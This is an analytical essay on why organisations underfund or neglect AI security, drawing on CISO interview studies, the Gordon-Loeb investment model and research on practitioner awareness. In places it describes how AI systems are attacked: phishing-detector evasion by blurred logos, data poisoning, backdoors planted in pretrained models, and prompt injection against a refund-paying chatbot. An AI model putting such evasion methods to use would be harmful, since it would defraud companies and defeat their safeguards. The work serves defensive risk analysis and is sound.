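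They also found that slightly more than half of the executives thought their own organisation spent too little. That figure seems to be based on 22 organisations, of which 10 considered their spending about right and 12 wanted to spend more. The executives were more critical of their peers: 64% said their peers spent too little, 7% said about the right amount, and 29% volunteered that their peers spent on the wrong things. As few as 14 answers would produce those percentages, so they deserve little weight, but it is striking that so many security chiefs thought other companies underspent.

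Most CISOs have their bosses' support, yet half still think the budget is too small. Staff shortages partly explain this, since money doesn't help a CISO who can't fill open jobs. CISOs may also trim their requests before anyone else sees them. Several of the people whom Ruth and colleagues interviewed were careful about what they asked for because they didn't want executives to think they were "crying wolf". If CISOs ask only for what they expect to get, a low rate of refusal is weaker evidence of generosity than it seems. This is probably the best reply that defenders of the underfunding view have to the 2015 results.

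Ruth and colleagues, a team from Stanford, Google and a German research centre, spoke to 15 current CISOs and one former CISO between June and September 2023. All were based in the United States and worked in technology, finance, healthcare or higher education. The researchers found them through professional networks and personal introductions, so, like IBM's contacts, they were not a random sample.

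Budgets were tighter in these accounts than in 2015. Some CISOs coped by dropping their lowest priorities. One said that the problems behind most successful attacks had known technical solutions, but that expense and labour kept companies from using them. Yet the CISOs didn't generally describe themselves as in conflict with bosses who wouldn't spend enough on security. One said, "My job isn't to make us the most secure", and explained that the main task was to help the chief executive meet the company's goals. Another thought that a company with a perfect security score was probably spending too much and might be hindering its own business.

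These CISOs often agreed with the decision to leave a risk alone, which doesn't fit the view that executives refuse what security experts ask for. A critic could say that the CISOs had absorbed their employers' priorities, and the CISOs could answer that a company exists to do something other than defend itself. When the researchers tallied the threats most on the CISOs' minds, stolen accounts and software flaws led the list. None of the six categories was about attacks on AI systems, although ChatGPT had been public for more than six months. If a security chief hadn't raised the problem, the board can hardly have refused money for it.

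The American government is the clearest exception. Moore and colleagues describe the experience of three federal officials, two state officials and one official from a large county. Their superiors agreed that security was important, but this did not lead to funding. One federal CISO who spotted a threat in 2014 had to put the purchase into his plan for 2017. Another needed approval from Congress to move more than $500,000, and had to go through a full acquisition process for anything over $3,000. He estimated that his agency was at least two years behind. He sometimes kept an old, expensive tool because he had no guarantee that he could keep the money to buy a better one.

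James Anderson's complaint about an unfunded programme came from the Air Force, and Lin was partly criticising federal agencies. Anderson and Lin may have been right about the institutions they knew best without describing how a bank or a retailer sets its budget.

### What boards understand

A board that is willing to spend enough on security still has to decide how much that is, and most directors can't judge this for themselves. *Inexpert Supervision*, by Lowry, Vance and Vance, first released in 2021, drew on interviews with board members and senior security experts. Directors without a security background tended to ask a CISO shallow questions, such as "How are we doing?", or whether something in the news could happen to their company. Some boards relied on the CISO to teach them the risks, the aims of the security programme and even how to supervise it.

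The arrangement gives a CISO a good deal of influence, but it also means nobody above her is likely to notice what she has missed. If she doesn't bring up the refund chatbot, a board like this will ask about it only after a newspaper reports a theft through another company's chatbot.

In 2013, Debi Ashenden and Angela Sasse published a study based on detailed interviews with five CISOs. The CISOs struggled for credibility inside their organisations. They felt they lacked power, were unsure what their role was supposed to be, and had trouble engaging with other employees. Ashenden and Sasse put some of the responsibility on the CISOs themselves, as their subtitle, *Their own worst enemy?*, suggests. Five interviews can show that the problem existed, but not how common it was.

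For his doctoral thesis, Da Silva interviewed 15 CISOs and six senior leaders and studied the annual reports of 18 UK-based organisations, most of them multinationals. He concluded that people had a poor understanding of what a CISO was for. In a 2022 paper, he and Rikke Bjerg Jensen compared the CISO to a soothsayer, someone who interprets a frightening and invisible threat for people who can't check the interpretation.

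Leaders who can't assess a CISO's warning might refuse a sensible request or approve an expensive product because the description scared them. Da Silva and Jensen found that the soothsayer's position could tempt CISOs into self-serving behaviour. Their work is therefore better evidence that boards fund security badly than that they always underfund it. Both mistakes seem likely with AI, where even the CISO may be guessing.

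Knowing more about business or security doesn't necessarily help people invest in security at the right time. In a 2019 study, Mohammad Jalali, Michael Siegel and Stuart Madnick tested this with a simulation game in which players ran a company and decided how much to invest in its cybersecurity. The game was difficult because protection took time to build and players couldn't predict when attacks would come. The researchers compared experienced professionals with an inexperienced group over 1,479 runs.

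The professionals understood the effect of delays no better than the beginners did. Over repeated runs, they were better at learning to invest before an attack, but both groups made similar errors in dealing with the uncertainty of attacks. Managers in a real company can't replay the same five years to learn from their mistakes. One CISO whom Ruth and colleagues interviewed said that a new control takes about a year to put in place after planning. A manager who pays for protection only after the first chatbot fraud could therefore spend generously and still wait about a year for it.

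A game can't reproduce office politics or the fear of losing a job, so it is weak evidence of how often real managers make this mistake. But it does show that people can underinvest at the crucial moment even when they care about security.

Recent research has not found leaders becoming indifferent to security again. In *Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity*, Tedeschi, Marzi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,083 managers across Europe, the UK and the United States and found that they increasingly saw cybersecurity as a source of competitive advantage, though their firms still faced limited resources, a shortage of skilled people and cultural resistance. Larger firms and those in high-tech industries tended to be more proactive. The sample is far bigger than in the interview studies, and surveying managers in general is a useful check on the views of CISOs, who have a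 stake in whether security is seen as underfunded. But managers who describe security as an advantage in a survey may not have approved any money for it.

*Beyond the firewall* (2026), an interview study by Cambridge Judge Business School and the cybersecurity company ISTARI, called for "sustained investment" and a long-term commitment from leaders. James Anderson's panel could have made the same recommendation in 1972. But ISTARI sells help with the problem, and a recommendation to invest doesn't establish that leaders were refusing to pay.

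If lack of money had been the main obstacle to securing AI, the security teams whose budgets were growing in 2015 should have been among the first to protect their companies' models. Yet five years later, few of the organisations that Microsoft interviewed knew much about adversarial machine learning. Many of them were cybersecurity firms, whose leaders presumably already believed that security was worth paying for. The comparison is rough, because the 2015 study and Microsoft's covered different organisations. Microsoft's team also interviewed developers and security staff, who may not have known what their boards would have approved. To test the underfunding view directly, researchers would have to ask CISOs whether they had ever requested money to secure an AI system, and what happened when they did.

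## The view that traditional threats should come first

The CISOs interviewed in 2023 worried most about stolen accounts and software flaws, and they may have been right. A CISO could reasonably argue that criminals already get what they want with stolen passwords, while attacks on models mostly happen in laboratories. On this view, companies were right to spend little on AI security and to put the money into login checks and patches, which also help protect their AI systems.

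### How attackers fooled real systems

In July 2022, Kathrin Grosse opened a research seminar on machine learning security with a talk about her survey, which had asked practitioners whether they protected their models. One replied, "Why do so?" Some industry participants at the seminar were just as doubtful about the research, and kept saying that "real attackers guess".

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. A gradient measures how much each small change to an input would change a model's answer, so an attacker can use it to choose which pixels to alter. Computing it exactly requires access to the model's internals. The team, which included staff from Meta and Norton, first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident they could trace to adversarial examples.

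*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* also uses data from a cybersecurity company's deep-learning phishing detector, which was in daily use. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 web pages, so experts had to check them by hand. Most of these pages looked different from anything in the training data. The researchers closely studied a small group of the others, and the paper's website has screenshots of 100 "evasive" pages.

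The fraudsters had used low-effort tricks that were decades old. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* is an unofficial copy of a MITRE ATLAS case that appears to describe the same pages. It reports 25 changes to the style of a company's name, 23 blurred logos and 20 cropped ones. These tricks got past the part of the system that compared a page's appearance with known brands, but other parts still identified the pages as phishing.

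The second case was Facebook's spam filter, which has four layers. The early layers stop bulk attacks, often without machine learning. Few messages reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. A spammer has to get past all four and may not get prompt feedback to learn from. Apruzzese and colleagues report that only a small portion of malicious activity gets through, and only with huge effort. One of them worked at Meta, so this is partly the company's description of its own product.

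The third case was a 2021 contest to fool phishing detectors. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, the organisers supplied ten phishing pages and seven models. Contestants had to rewrite each page's code so that it looked the same in a browser but every model classified it as legitimate. A perfect score took at least 70 queries. The winning team needed 320 and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted last. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes in queries, but a criminal who pays staff by the hour might well prefer the third-placed team's method.

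Academic work rarely considered such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Three papers gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

The phishing study looked at pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed the best attacks, which make the detector confident that a page is legitimate and so never reach the experts. The researchers concede that they can't prove that real attackers never compute gradients. But a CISO doesn't need that proof to set her priorities. If a blurred logo is enough to fool a model, few criminals will bother with anything more sophisticated, and she can reasonably deal with blurred logos first.

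### How much access attackers have

Many laboratory attacks also assume access that outsiders rarely get. Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). They recruited through social media, online communities and personal contacts, and about three quarters of the respondents' companies were headquartered in North America or Europe.

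Of the 16 data poisoning papers compared with practice, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10 to 30% of the training data. In the survey, 71.6% of respondents said that outsiders had no access to their training data. Only 4.1% gave outsiders both the model itself and a way to submit inputs, which an attacker needs to compute gradients directly and use them. Most of the published attacks that work without seeing inside the model needed 100 to 1,000 queries or set no limit on them, but 36.5% of respondents allowed outsiders no queries and about 15% allowed fewer than 100.

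Grosse and colleagues concluded that research is often "too generous" to the attacker, but they also found that all six of the attacks they examined were possible at some companies. The share of exposed systems rose from 4.1% to 34.6% if the attacker didn't need to see inside the model. Nearly half of the respondents took a model from someone else and trained it further, so an attacker could plant a backdoor before the company received it. Restricting access to training data doesn't always prevent tampering, because one in ten of the respondents who did so had taken more than three quarters of the data from public sources, where a stranger might already have altered it.

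Even where an attack is possible, defending against it may cost more than the attack would. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), compared an ordinary model with a "robust" one, trained to resist deliberate manipulation. Robust models usually make more mistakes on inputs that nobody has manipulated, and training one can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing.

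Suppose a fraud checker handles 10,000 transactions, of which attackers have disguised 100. An ordinary model that is 95% accurate on the other 9,900 makes 495 mistakes on them. If it also misses all 100 disguised transactions, it makes 595 mistakes in total. A model trained to resist such attacks, and equally accurate on both kinds of transaction, must be at least 94.05% accurate to do as well. If the extra training lowers its accuracy to 94%, it makes 600 mistakes, and the company is better off with the ordinary model even before paying for the training.

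This assumes that a successful attack costs no more than an ordinary mistake. Raff and colleagues call that unrealistic and give the example of a loan. An ordinary borrower whom the model wrongly approves may still repay, but a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. If each successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the robust model breaks even at about 86% accuracy, and many more companies should want one.

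Raff and colleagues still judged attacks improbable "in most business contexts". They reasoned from what each kind of attacker would need and gain, and did not count actual attacks. Raff worked at the security company CrowdStrike when the paper came out, but he had done the research at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. The paper recommends safeguards outside the model instead of robust training. A cap on the refunds a chatbot can give is one example. A company that followed this advice could still do a fair amount of AI security work.

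### What AI agents changed

None of this work measured the risk to an AI agent that reads strangers' emails and can pay refunds. The phishing pages date from four months before the release of ChatGPT. Grosse and colleagues did not send their questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and Raff and colleagues' calculation covers models that make predictions.

Many of the obstacles in the older studies matter less for an agent whose job requires it to accept text from outsiders. The attacker doesn't need gradients or the model's files, and can write an instruction in ordinary English and try again if it fails. The finding that real attackers guess was reassuring when the target was an image classifier, but it is closer to a warning for chatbots, because guessing works well against them.

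The damage from a mistake also differs. A classifier's mistake produces one wrong label, which a person or another system may catch, while an agent can act on its mistake with whatever tools it has.

The older argument still holds for some systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) is about models that detect intruders in network traffic. Outsiders can't see inside these models, which aren't designed to answer outside queries. Traffic also has to follow technical rules, so an attacker can't change it as freely as the pixels of an image. The paper describes most defences against gradient attacks in this field as resource-intensive, with little benefit. A CISO in 2026 could therefore be right to ignore such attacks on her intrusion detector but still need to secure a refund chatbot.

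### A formula for security spending

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. In their model, v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra, and L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance of an attack. For simplicity, this example assumes that an attack is certain, so L is just the loss and v is the chance of a breach.

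If the company spends z dollars, the chance of a breach falls from v to v/(az + 1), where a measures how effective the spending is. Spending 1/a dollars halves the chance. With a = 0.00001, the first $100,000 halves it and another $100,000 lowers it to a third of v, so each dollar reduces the chance by less than the one before.

The company wants to minimise its spending plus its remaining expected loss, z + vL/(az + 1). It should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens when avL/(az + 1)² = 1. Solving for z gives:

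z = (√(vaL) − 1)/a

If vaL is 1 or less, even the first dollar prevents no more than a dollar of loss, and the company should spend nothing.

Suppose a company has a potential loss of $4 million and a = 0.00001. If the chance of a breach is 50%, vaL is 20 and the best spending is about $347,000. At 10%, vaL is 4 and the best spending is $100,000. Spending that much halves the expected loss from $400,000 to $200,000, so the company comes out $100,000 ahead. At 2%, vaL is 0.8. The first dollar would reduce the expected loss by only 80 cents, so the company should spend nothing, although a breach would still cost it $4 million.

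Two equally careful CISOs could look at the same chatbot and reach opposite decisions because one puts the chance of a breach at 2% and the other at 10%. Both have few past incidents to base their estimates on. Gordon and Loeb admit there is no simple way to find these probabilities.

The answer also depends on how well the available controls work, as the same formula shows when a changes.

| Chance of a breach | $10,000 halves it | $100,000 halves it | $1 million halves it |
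|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $18,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 10% | $53,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $131,000 | $347,000 | $414,000 |

Some spending makes sense even if the CISO puts the risk at 2%, provided the controls are very good. If the controls are poor, even the CISO who believes the risk is 10% should spend nothing. The CISO who puts it at 50% should spend more with poor controls than in any other case in the table, and would still face about a 35% chance of a breach.

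The refund cap resembles the left-hand column, since an engineer can write and test it in two weeks. The comparison is much the same, although the cap doesn't fit the formula exactly because it limits the size of the loss, which Gordon and Loeb treat as fixed. A CISO who puts traditional threats first has a good reason to refuse an expensive filter that may not work, but much less reason to refuse the cap.

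Gordon and Loeb tried a second formula, in which protecting something very vulnerable is extremely expensive. With a potential loss of $400,000 and the parameter a again set to 0.00001, the company should spend nothing if the chance of a breach is below roughly 10% or above roughly 70%. A CISO might say that prompt injection is in the upper range and that money spent fighting it is wasted. But the company in the model can only choose how much to spend on protection, while a real company can also take the payment tool away from the chatbot.

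### The 37% ceiling

In the model's best-known result, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend under either of their formulas is less than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. For the simpler formula used above, the limit is 25%, which the $100,000 example reaches exactly. These percentages apply to the expected loss, so a salesman who starts from the full $4 million is using the wrong figure.

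The proof assumes that the company weighs an expected dollar of loss the same as a dollar of spending, and that no loss is catastrophic. It also assumes that the company already has some security, so new protection has no start-up cost. This often isn't true for AI security. Suppose the company with the 10% risk must first pay $50,000 to find somebody who understands the chatbot. The project is still worthwhile, but its total cost is now $150,000, which is 37.5% of the expected loss and over the ceiling. A start-up cost of $120,000 would exceed the $100,000 gain, so the company should not invest at all.

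Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling applied to every formula that met their basic conditions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), showed that it does not. His examples start from threats that enough money can remove completely. Suppose spending $400,000 would eliminate an expected loss of the same amount. Under one of his formulas, the best choice is to spend close to $200,000, or half the expected loss, because the second $200,000 would prevent only about another $100,000 of loss. He then adjusted the formula to satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions without changing that result. When he relaxed their smoothness condition, the best spending could approach 100% of the expected loss.

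Willemson adds that there is no reason to think any of Gordon and Loeb's formulas describes a real threat. The model helps explain why sensible people disagree, but 37% is a poor rule for setting an AI security budget.

### Whether the basics protect AI too

Another advantage of ordinary security is that one control can protect many systems. Suppose a company has five systems, one of them a chatbot, and each has a 2% chance of a $4 million breach through a stolen password. If spending $100,000 halves the risk for one system, the company should spend nothing to protect the chatbot alone. But if the same login check covers all five, the combined expected loss is $400,000 and the company should spend $100,000. Gordon and Loeb did not model investments that protect several sets of information, so their formula tends to undervalue basic controls like this one.

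Basic security also helps protect the chatbot itself, including its passwords and model files. In the phishing and Facebook cases, much of the protection came from the parts of the system around the deep-learning model. Even for prompt injection, David C recommends mostly familiar measures, such as limited privileges and good logs. An attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right, so any competent monitoring team could look for a burst of failed refund requests as a sign of an attack.

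The reply to this view is that prompt injection may never have a reliable fix, as David C warned in December 2025. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that has its own powers and that an outsider may always be able to trick into using them.

Simon Willison (2025), a software developer whose advice on privileges David C repeats, objects to the common argument that a filter which works 99% of the time is good enough. Developers can block SQL injection completely, and if they make a mistake, fixing it restores full protection. A filter that misses 1% of attacks is much weaker than it sounds because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, somebody who sends 100 differently worded emails has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

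I think Willison is right about an agent that can make unlimited payments. For the retailer's chatbot, a 99% filter plus the refund cap may be adequate, though the cap provides most of the protection.

Not all basic security work protects AI systems automatically. A patching programme can protect a chatbot's server even if the security team has never heard of the chatbot. Limiting privileges is just as old an idea, but somebody has to apply it to that particular chatbot, preferably before launch. A CISO who puts traditional threats first has a strong case for delaying robust training and doubting filters, but a weak one if it means that nobody reviews what the company's agents can do.

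A security leader might prefer to wait until losses show that the problem is serious. David C recalls that SQL injection came to light in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL databases but few had dealt with the risk. Better default settings and methods came only after a decade of breaches, and the attack is now rare. Companies that waited and escaped a breach eventually got most of the protection with their ordinary software. Companies that wait for a similar fix for prompt injection may never get one.

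## The view that skills and divided responsibility are the obstacle

Suppose the retailer's board reads about a theft through another company's chatbot and gives its CISO an extra £100,000 to secure the retailer's own chatbot. Her analysts can trace a stolen password, but none of them has tested a language model. The data scientists who know the model well have never had to think about attackers, and their manager wants them working on the next product. She advertises for somebody who can do both jobs and gets few plausible applicants. By December she has spent most of the money on a prompt injection filter, which she could buy without changing anybody's job.

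On this view, companies neglect AI security because they haven't trained anyone to do it or made anyone responsible for it, and a bigger budget will change little until they do. The Microsoft interviews of 2020 fit this explanation, since few of the organisations knew much about adversarial machine learning. Other researchers have since asked model developers why they don't defend their models.

### Why model builders don't defend their models

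Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers with one to 14 years of experience. Some forecast sales or transcribed conference calls, and one worked with classified military data. The researchers recruited participants through Upwork, a freelancing website, and paid each $89 for a 90-minute interview. They didn't mention security in the advertisement, to avoid attracting people who already cared about it.

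Nearly half of the participants did not know about adversarial machine learning. Only one had ever put a defence against it in place, only one tested models for such weaknesses before release, and none monitored models for attacks afterwards. Mink and colleagues trace this to three barriers.

First, participants had little reason to learn about attacks on models and few sources to learn from. Their field produces more research than anyone can follow, so they learned what a project, an employer or a degree required, which almost never included such attacks. Company security training covered passwords and phishing. Some participants took professional security certificates because clients demanded them, but the researchers knew of no certificate in adversarial machine learning at the time. Three participants had encountered the subject at university. Each could name a threat, but none could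 describe a concrete way to protect the data or the model. Others had come across the subject by chance on a podcast or a blog.

The second barrier is that participants couldn't judge the risk. They tested their models constantly, but mostly for accuracy. One data scientist promised colleagues a treat if they could break a new model. This is close to what professionals hired to attack systems do, but a few people typing odd inputs are unlikely to find the subtler attacks. Other participants were confident for bad reasons. An attacker can often create adversarial examples by studying a model's answers, but one participant, whose company's models answered queries from outside, believed the attacker would have to get deep into the company's own systems. A data science manager in banking trusted the security team to stop any attack before it reached the models, but a dishonest client with a valid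 login could extract private data without breaking in.

If a CISO had asked either of them to estimate the chance of an attack for her risk register, she would probably have got a low number with no basis. Under the Gordon and Loeb formula, an estimate of 2% instead of 10% can reduce the recommended investment to zero.

The third barrier is how companies divide the work. A backdoor enters a model through its training data, so the people who collect the data or train the model have to stop it, but the damage appears only once customers are using the product. Several data scientists didn't know how their data had been gathered or whether anyone had checked it. An engineer who collected data knew little about the models it was for. The security team was often even further removed from the work, and the banking manager said the two teams had never worked on a project together.

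At the retailer, customer service would collect the fraudulent complaints, data scientists would train the chatbot on them, and finance would see the refunds go out. None of them would see enough to recognise an attack.

The participants gave different answers when asked who was responsible for protecting the models. An engineer with 14 years of experience said, "It's not my problem, actually," and thought it was a security programmer's. Others suggested the web developers, the IT staff or the owner of the company. Only one participant reported a team dedicated to the problem. A few people did extra work out of conscience, such as a software engineer who removed private information from a dataset without being asked.

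Several toolkits for testing and defending models already existed, but none of the participants knew of any. Price can't have deterred them from using tools they had never heard of, so this is some of the best evidence that money was not the first obstacle.

Mink and colleagues warn against generalising from freelancers to the whole profession. Freelancers may also know less than permanent staff about what a company's security team does, so the interviews could exaggerate the isolation. The researchers didn't interview the security teams, and the bank's team may have understood the models better than the manager realised.

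### What model builders think security means

A 2021 survey by Boenisch and colleagues had already scored practitioners' awareness of attacks on models, privacy and ordinary security, and found it generally low. Its title quotes a participant: "I never thought about securing my machine learning systems." *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey led by Kathrin Grosse, puts the number of participants in the 2021 survey at 83, while *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), by Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, puts it at 72.

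More education in general did not seem to help. *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reports that Boenisch's survey found no correlation between education and security awareness. The paper's own interviews with 15 people at European start-ups with fewer than 200 employees were consistent with this. Nine of the 14 who described their education had a PhD. All 15 were knowledgeable about machine learning but familiar with few of the attacks on it.

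Bieringer and Grosse asked each participant to draw how a project worked, from the data to the finished product, and then to mark where someone might attack it. (The paper dates the interviews to 2019, which is probably wrong because it also says they took place remotely due to COVID-19.) Many participants began describing an attack on a model and ended up describing an ordinary break-in. One moved from how someone might fool a model to whether the attacker would have the right access keys. Another took "backdoor" to mean malicious code in a software library, although the researchers meant a backdoor in the model itself.

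Participants also viewed the two kinds of attack differently. They took ordinary threats such as stolen passwords for granted, but four of the 15 passed responsibility for attacks on models to somebody else, such as a client or another team. Seven doubted that anyone would have the motive or the ability to attack a model. One who worked in medicine couldn't see what anyone would gain by fooling the model.

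They may sometimes have been right, and the confusion between the two fields was less harmful than it sounds. Most participants described the model as one step in a longer process, and some also described the product around it, where many of the best protections are. Eight participants had also taken steps that would make an attack harder, often without thinking of them as security. Some had people check the model's output, and others retrained the model when its confidence was low. A company could therefore be safer than its staff's answers suggested. But a manager who doesn't know that a human check is also a defence may remove it to save money.

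One participant, who worked in cybersecurity, had seen criminals exploit gaps in AI systems to commit semi-automated fraud, probably without knowing that their method had an academic name.

### Whether people know more now

Most of these interviews were about predictive or classification models, and language models have since made AI security much harder to overlook. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) still describes awareness as generally low and attributes this to universities teaching future practitioners little about security. But it relies partly on Boenisch's survey, so it is weak evidence that awareness had not improved by 2025.

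Kakkad and colleagues offer newer but limited evidence from a survey of 12 professionals. They recruited some at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and the rest through a message board for their university's alumni. People with a background in security tended to be more concerned about attacks on AI, but the survey found no such link for people with a background in machine learning.

This is what the skills view would predict, since it suggests that people who build models don't learn on the job to worry about attackers. But the statistics are fragile. For the two measures of security background, the probability of seeing a link this strong by chance was 0.017 and 0.035. For machine learning, it was 0.056 and 0.101. Researchers usually require a figure below 0.05, so one of the machine-learning results only just missed. Kakkad and colleagues also ran six of these tests, and running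 more tests makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. A standard correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.008, and neither security result would meet it.

They also studied 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University, most of whom specialised in information security. Nearly all had played capture-the-flag games, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden code. Nine had learned about attacks on websites from these games, but only one about adversarial machine learning. The researchers then gave them two new games. In the harder one, a bakery's chatbot learned from customers' messages, and players had to send it misleading ones until it mistook the best-selling cookie for something else. Afterwards, more students saw a connection between machine learning and security.

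Eight of the 15 students thought a quarter of an hour was long enough for the harder game. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to retrain a security team, but the students were enthusiasts, and the survey didn't test whether they could protect a real chatbot.

Security staff who already use language models seem to know a good deal more than the model builders did. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 security operations centre staff from 17 organisations, conducted between January 2025 and April 2026. These centres watch for intrusions and respond to them. The interviews were mainly about AI for defence. The interviewers asked about five risks, including invented answers and leaked data, and deliberately left out prompt injection and data poisoning, but participants repeatedly brought them up.

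This contrasts sharply with the security analyst who told Microsoft in 2020 that such attacks looked futuristic. Part of the difference may be that Thurner and colleagues chose people with hands-on experience of language models and turned away three who had none. Their participants were also security staff, whereas Mink and Bieringer had mostly spoken to people who build models, so the two groups may always have differed.

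None of these studies set out to interview people who connect language models to payment systems. For that work, a lack of skills has probably become less of an obstacle and divided responsibility more of one. Any competent engineer can cap the refunds a chatbot pays out, and seeing the need for a cap doesn't require understanding how a neural network learns. 80,000 Hours' *AI security*, a guide from an organisation that gives career advice, tells experienced security professionals that the methods and mindset are similar to those of other cyber work. The guide is meant to recruit them, but the refund example supports its claim.

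It is probably harder to settle who is responsible for securing an AI system now than it was in 2020. Back then, a company with a machine-learning model usually employed someone who had built it. Today a customer service manager can rent a model, connect it to the order database and have an AI agent working within weeks, without involving a data scientist or the security team. Even if everyone Thurner and colleagues interviewed could explain prompt injection, such an agent could still go live without any of them seeing it.

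### Why security staff hold back

Even security staff who know about the attacks don't always want the job of securing AI systems. In 2023 Harriet Farlow, a former acting technical director of the AI hub at the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, founded Mileva Security Labs, which sells AI security training and consulting. She told UNSW BusinessThink, in *Harriet Farlow's AI cybersecurity journey to startup leadership*, that the agency took AI security very seriously in 2022, while most private organisations she met at conferences had never heard of it. Much of her evidence that the problem was real was classified, so she couldn't show it to customers.

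Farlow thinks marketing has worn security staff out. For more than a decade, salespeople have promised them that AI products would transform their work, and many of those products did little. When language models arrived, many security professionals assumed they were hearing the same pitch again. Thurner and colleagues cite earlier interview studies that give this view some support. In those studies, security teams made little use of AI tools because the alarms were unreliable and nobody could test the models well enough for high-security work.

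Fatigue may explain why a CISO stops listening when someone mentions AI, but it is a poor reason to leave AI systems unprotected. If she thinks most AI products are badly made, she has more reason to check the ones her company uses.

Some of the tiredness comes from overwork. Business Report's *How AI is fueling burnout among cybersecurity professionals*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, describes a woman who left cybersecurity after nearly ten years. AI tools had given her more alerts and more flaws in AI-written code to deal with, while her team was under pressure to use AI to become more productive. She needed fewer alerts or more colleagues. Better information about language models might persuade a sceptic, but it would not have reduced her workload.

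Farlow adds that security professionals and AI researchers read different things and go to different conferences, so a good argument in one group may never reach the other. They also use the same terms differently. In cybersecurity, a red team usually imitates a realistic attacker, and the profession has formal procedures for reporting what the team finds. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) contrasts this mature practice with AI red-teaming, which has become popular only recently. A CISO who pays for an AI red team may therefore expect an attempt to steal refunds but receive a list of offensive chatbot responses.

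"Security" and "safety" cause similar trouble. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns unintended failures to safety and deliberate attacks to security, and notes that the two research communities developed separately. People don't keep to that division. In *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, Farlow observes that AI security became a huge topic in 2026, but that people often use the term differently from earlier researchers. One of her conference talks, listed on Black Hat MEA's *Harriet Farlow* page, is titled "Cyber security is a subset of AI security". NIST's draft profile instead fits AI into a cybersecurity framework.

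Farlow argues that security professionals protect their employer from problems such as ransomware, privacy breaches and failed compliance audits, while AI safety researchers worry about what very capable AI systems could do to society, including if people lose control of them. In her view, security staff don't necessarily reject those worries, but nobody pays them to act on them. Their employers set their priorities, choose their training and judge their performance.

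This explains why a bank's security team might take little interest in whether a future AI system could escape human control. It doesn't explain why the same team would ignore a chatbot that can give away the bank's money, since the bank itself would bear the loss. The distinction matters most for attacks that would mainly hurt outsiders, because an analyst who protects only her employer will give them too little attention. Ross Anderson gave much the same reason for companies underspending on security.

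Farlow also often hears potential clients say that they use Microsoft and that Microsoft is responsible for their security. Some organisations trusted their suppliers similarly in 2020, but no supplier can know how large a refund a retailer will let its chatbot pay.

All this is the testimony of one practitioner, Farlow, who has a commercial interest in it. *Society, Sacrifice, and Realistic Attack Scenarios* (Pandagle, 2026), an interview with her, lists as a main point that most AI security failures begin with a gap in literacy rather than technology. That claim would help a company that sells courses, as hers does. Farlow also says that people who finish her course are usually alarmed about AI risks, but they or their employers had paid to attend. On the other hand, she described a culture of "sticking your head in the sand" to a business school's magazine, which is unlikely to flatter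 future clients.

### Whether training is just another budget decision

Training and engineers' time cost money, so a defender of the underfunding view could say that a company with no trained staff and nobody responsible for AI security has decided not to pay for them. Some industry surveys rank lack of skills above lack of money as the main obstacle, but a CISO who can't match a technology company's salaries might well report that as a skills shortage.

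The interviews by Mink and colleagues partly support this objection. The engineer who said security wasn't his problem also said his project schedules were too tight to leave time or energy for defences. Another participant wanted time set aside just to understand the subject. The data scientist who worked with military data thought a proper defence would take three or four very expensive specialists and cost millions of dollars a year.

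Farlow's experience also supports it. Mileva won contracts, but large organisations took so long to buy and pay that she had to let most of her staff go. She argues that regulation can help because compliance requirements create budgets, which pay for the training that produces experts, so by her account money comes before skills.

But in the study by Mink and colleagues, companies were already paying for their data scientists to attend conferences, hackathons and lunchtime talks. No participant reported a session on attacks against models. One said his company wanted talks on subjects outside people's usual work, but when asked, he said none had been about security. A talk on data poisoning would have cost no more than a talk on anything else, but apparently nobody thought to suggest one.

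The cost also depends on how much protection a company needs. A military contractor that expects foreign intelligence agencies to attack its models may well need several specialists. The retailer could start with much less. Suppose one of its analysts spends three days learning how attacks on language models work, then reviews ten AI tools a year at one day each. Those 13 days are about 6% of a 220-day working year. If she costs the company £80,000 a year, the work costs about £4,700. The refund cap would also take two weeks of an engineer's time.

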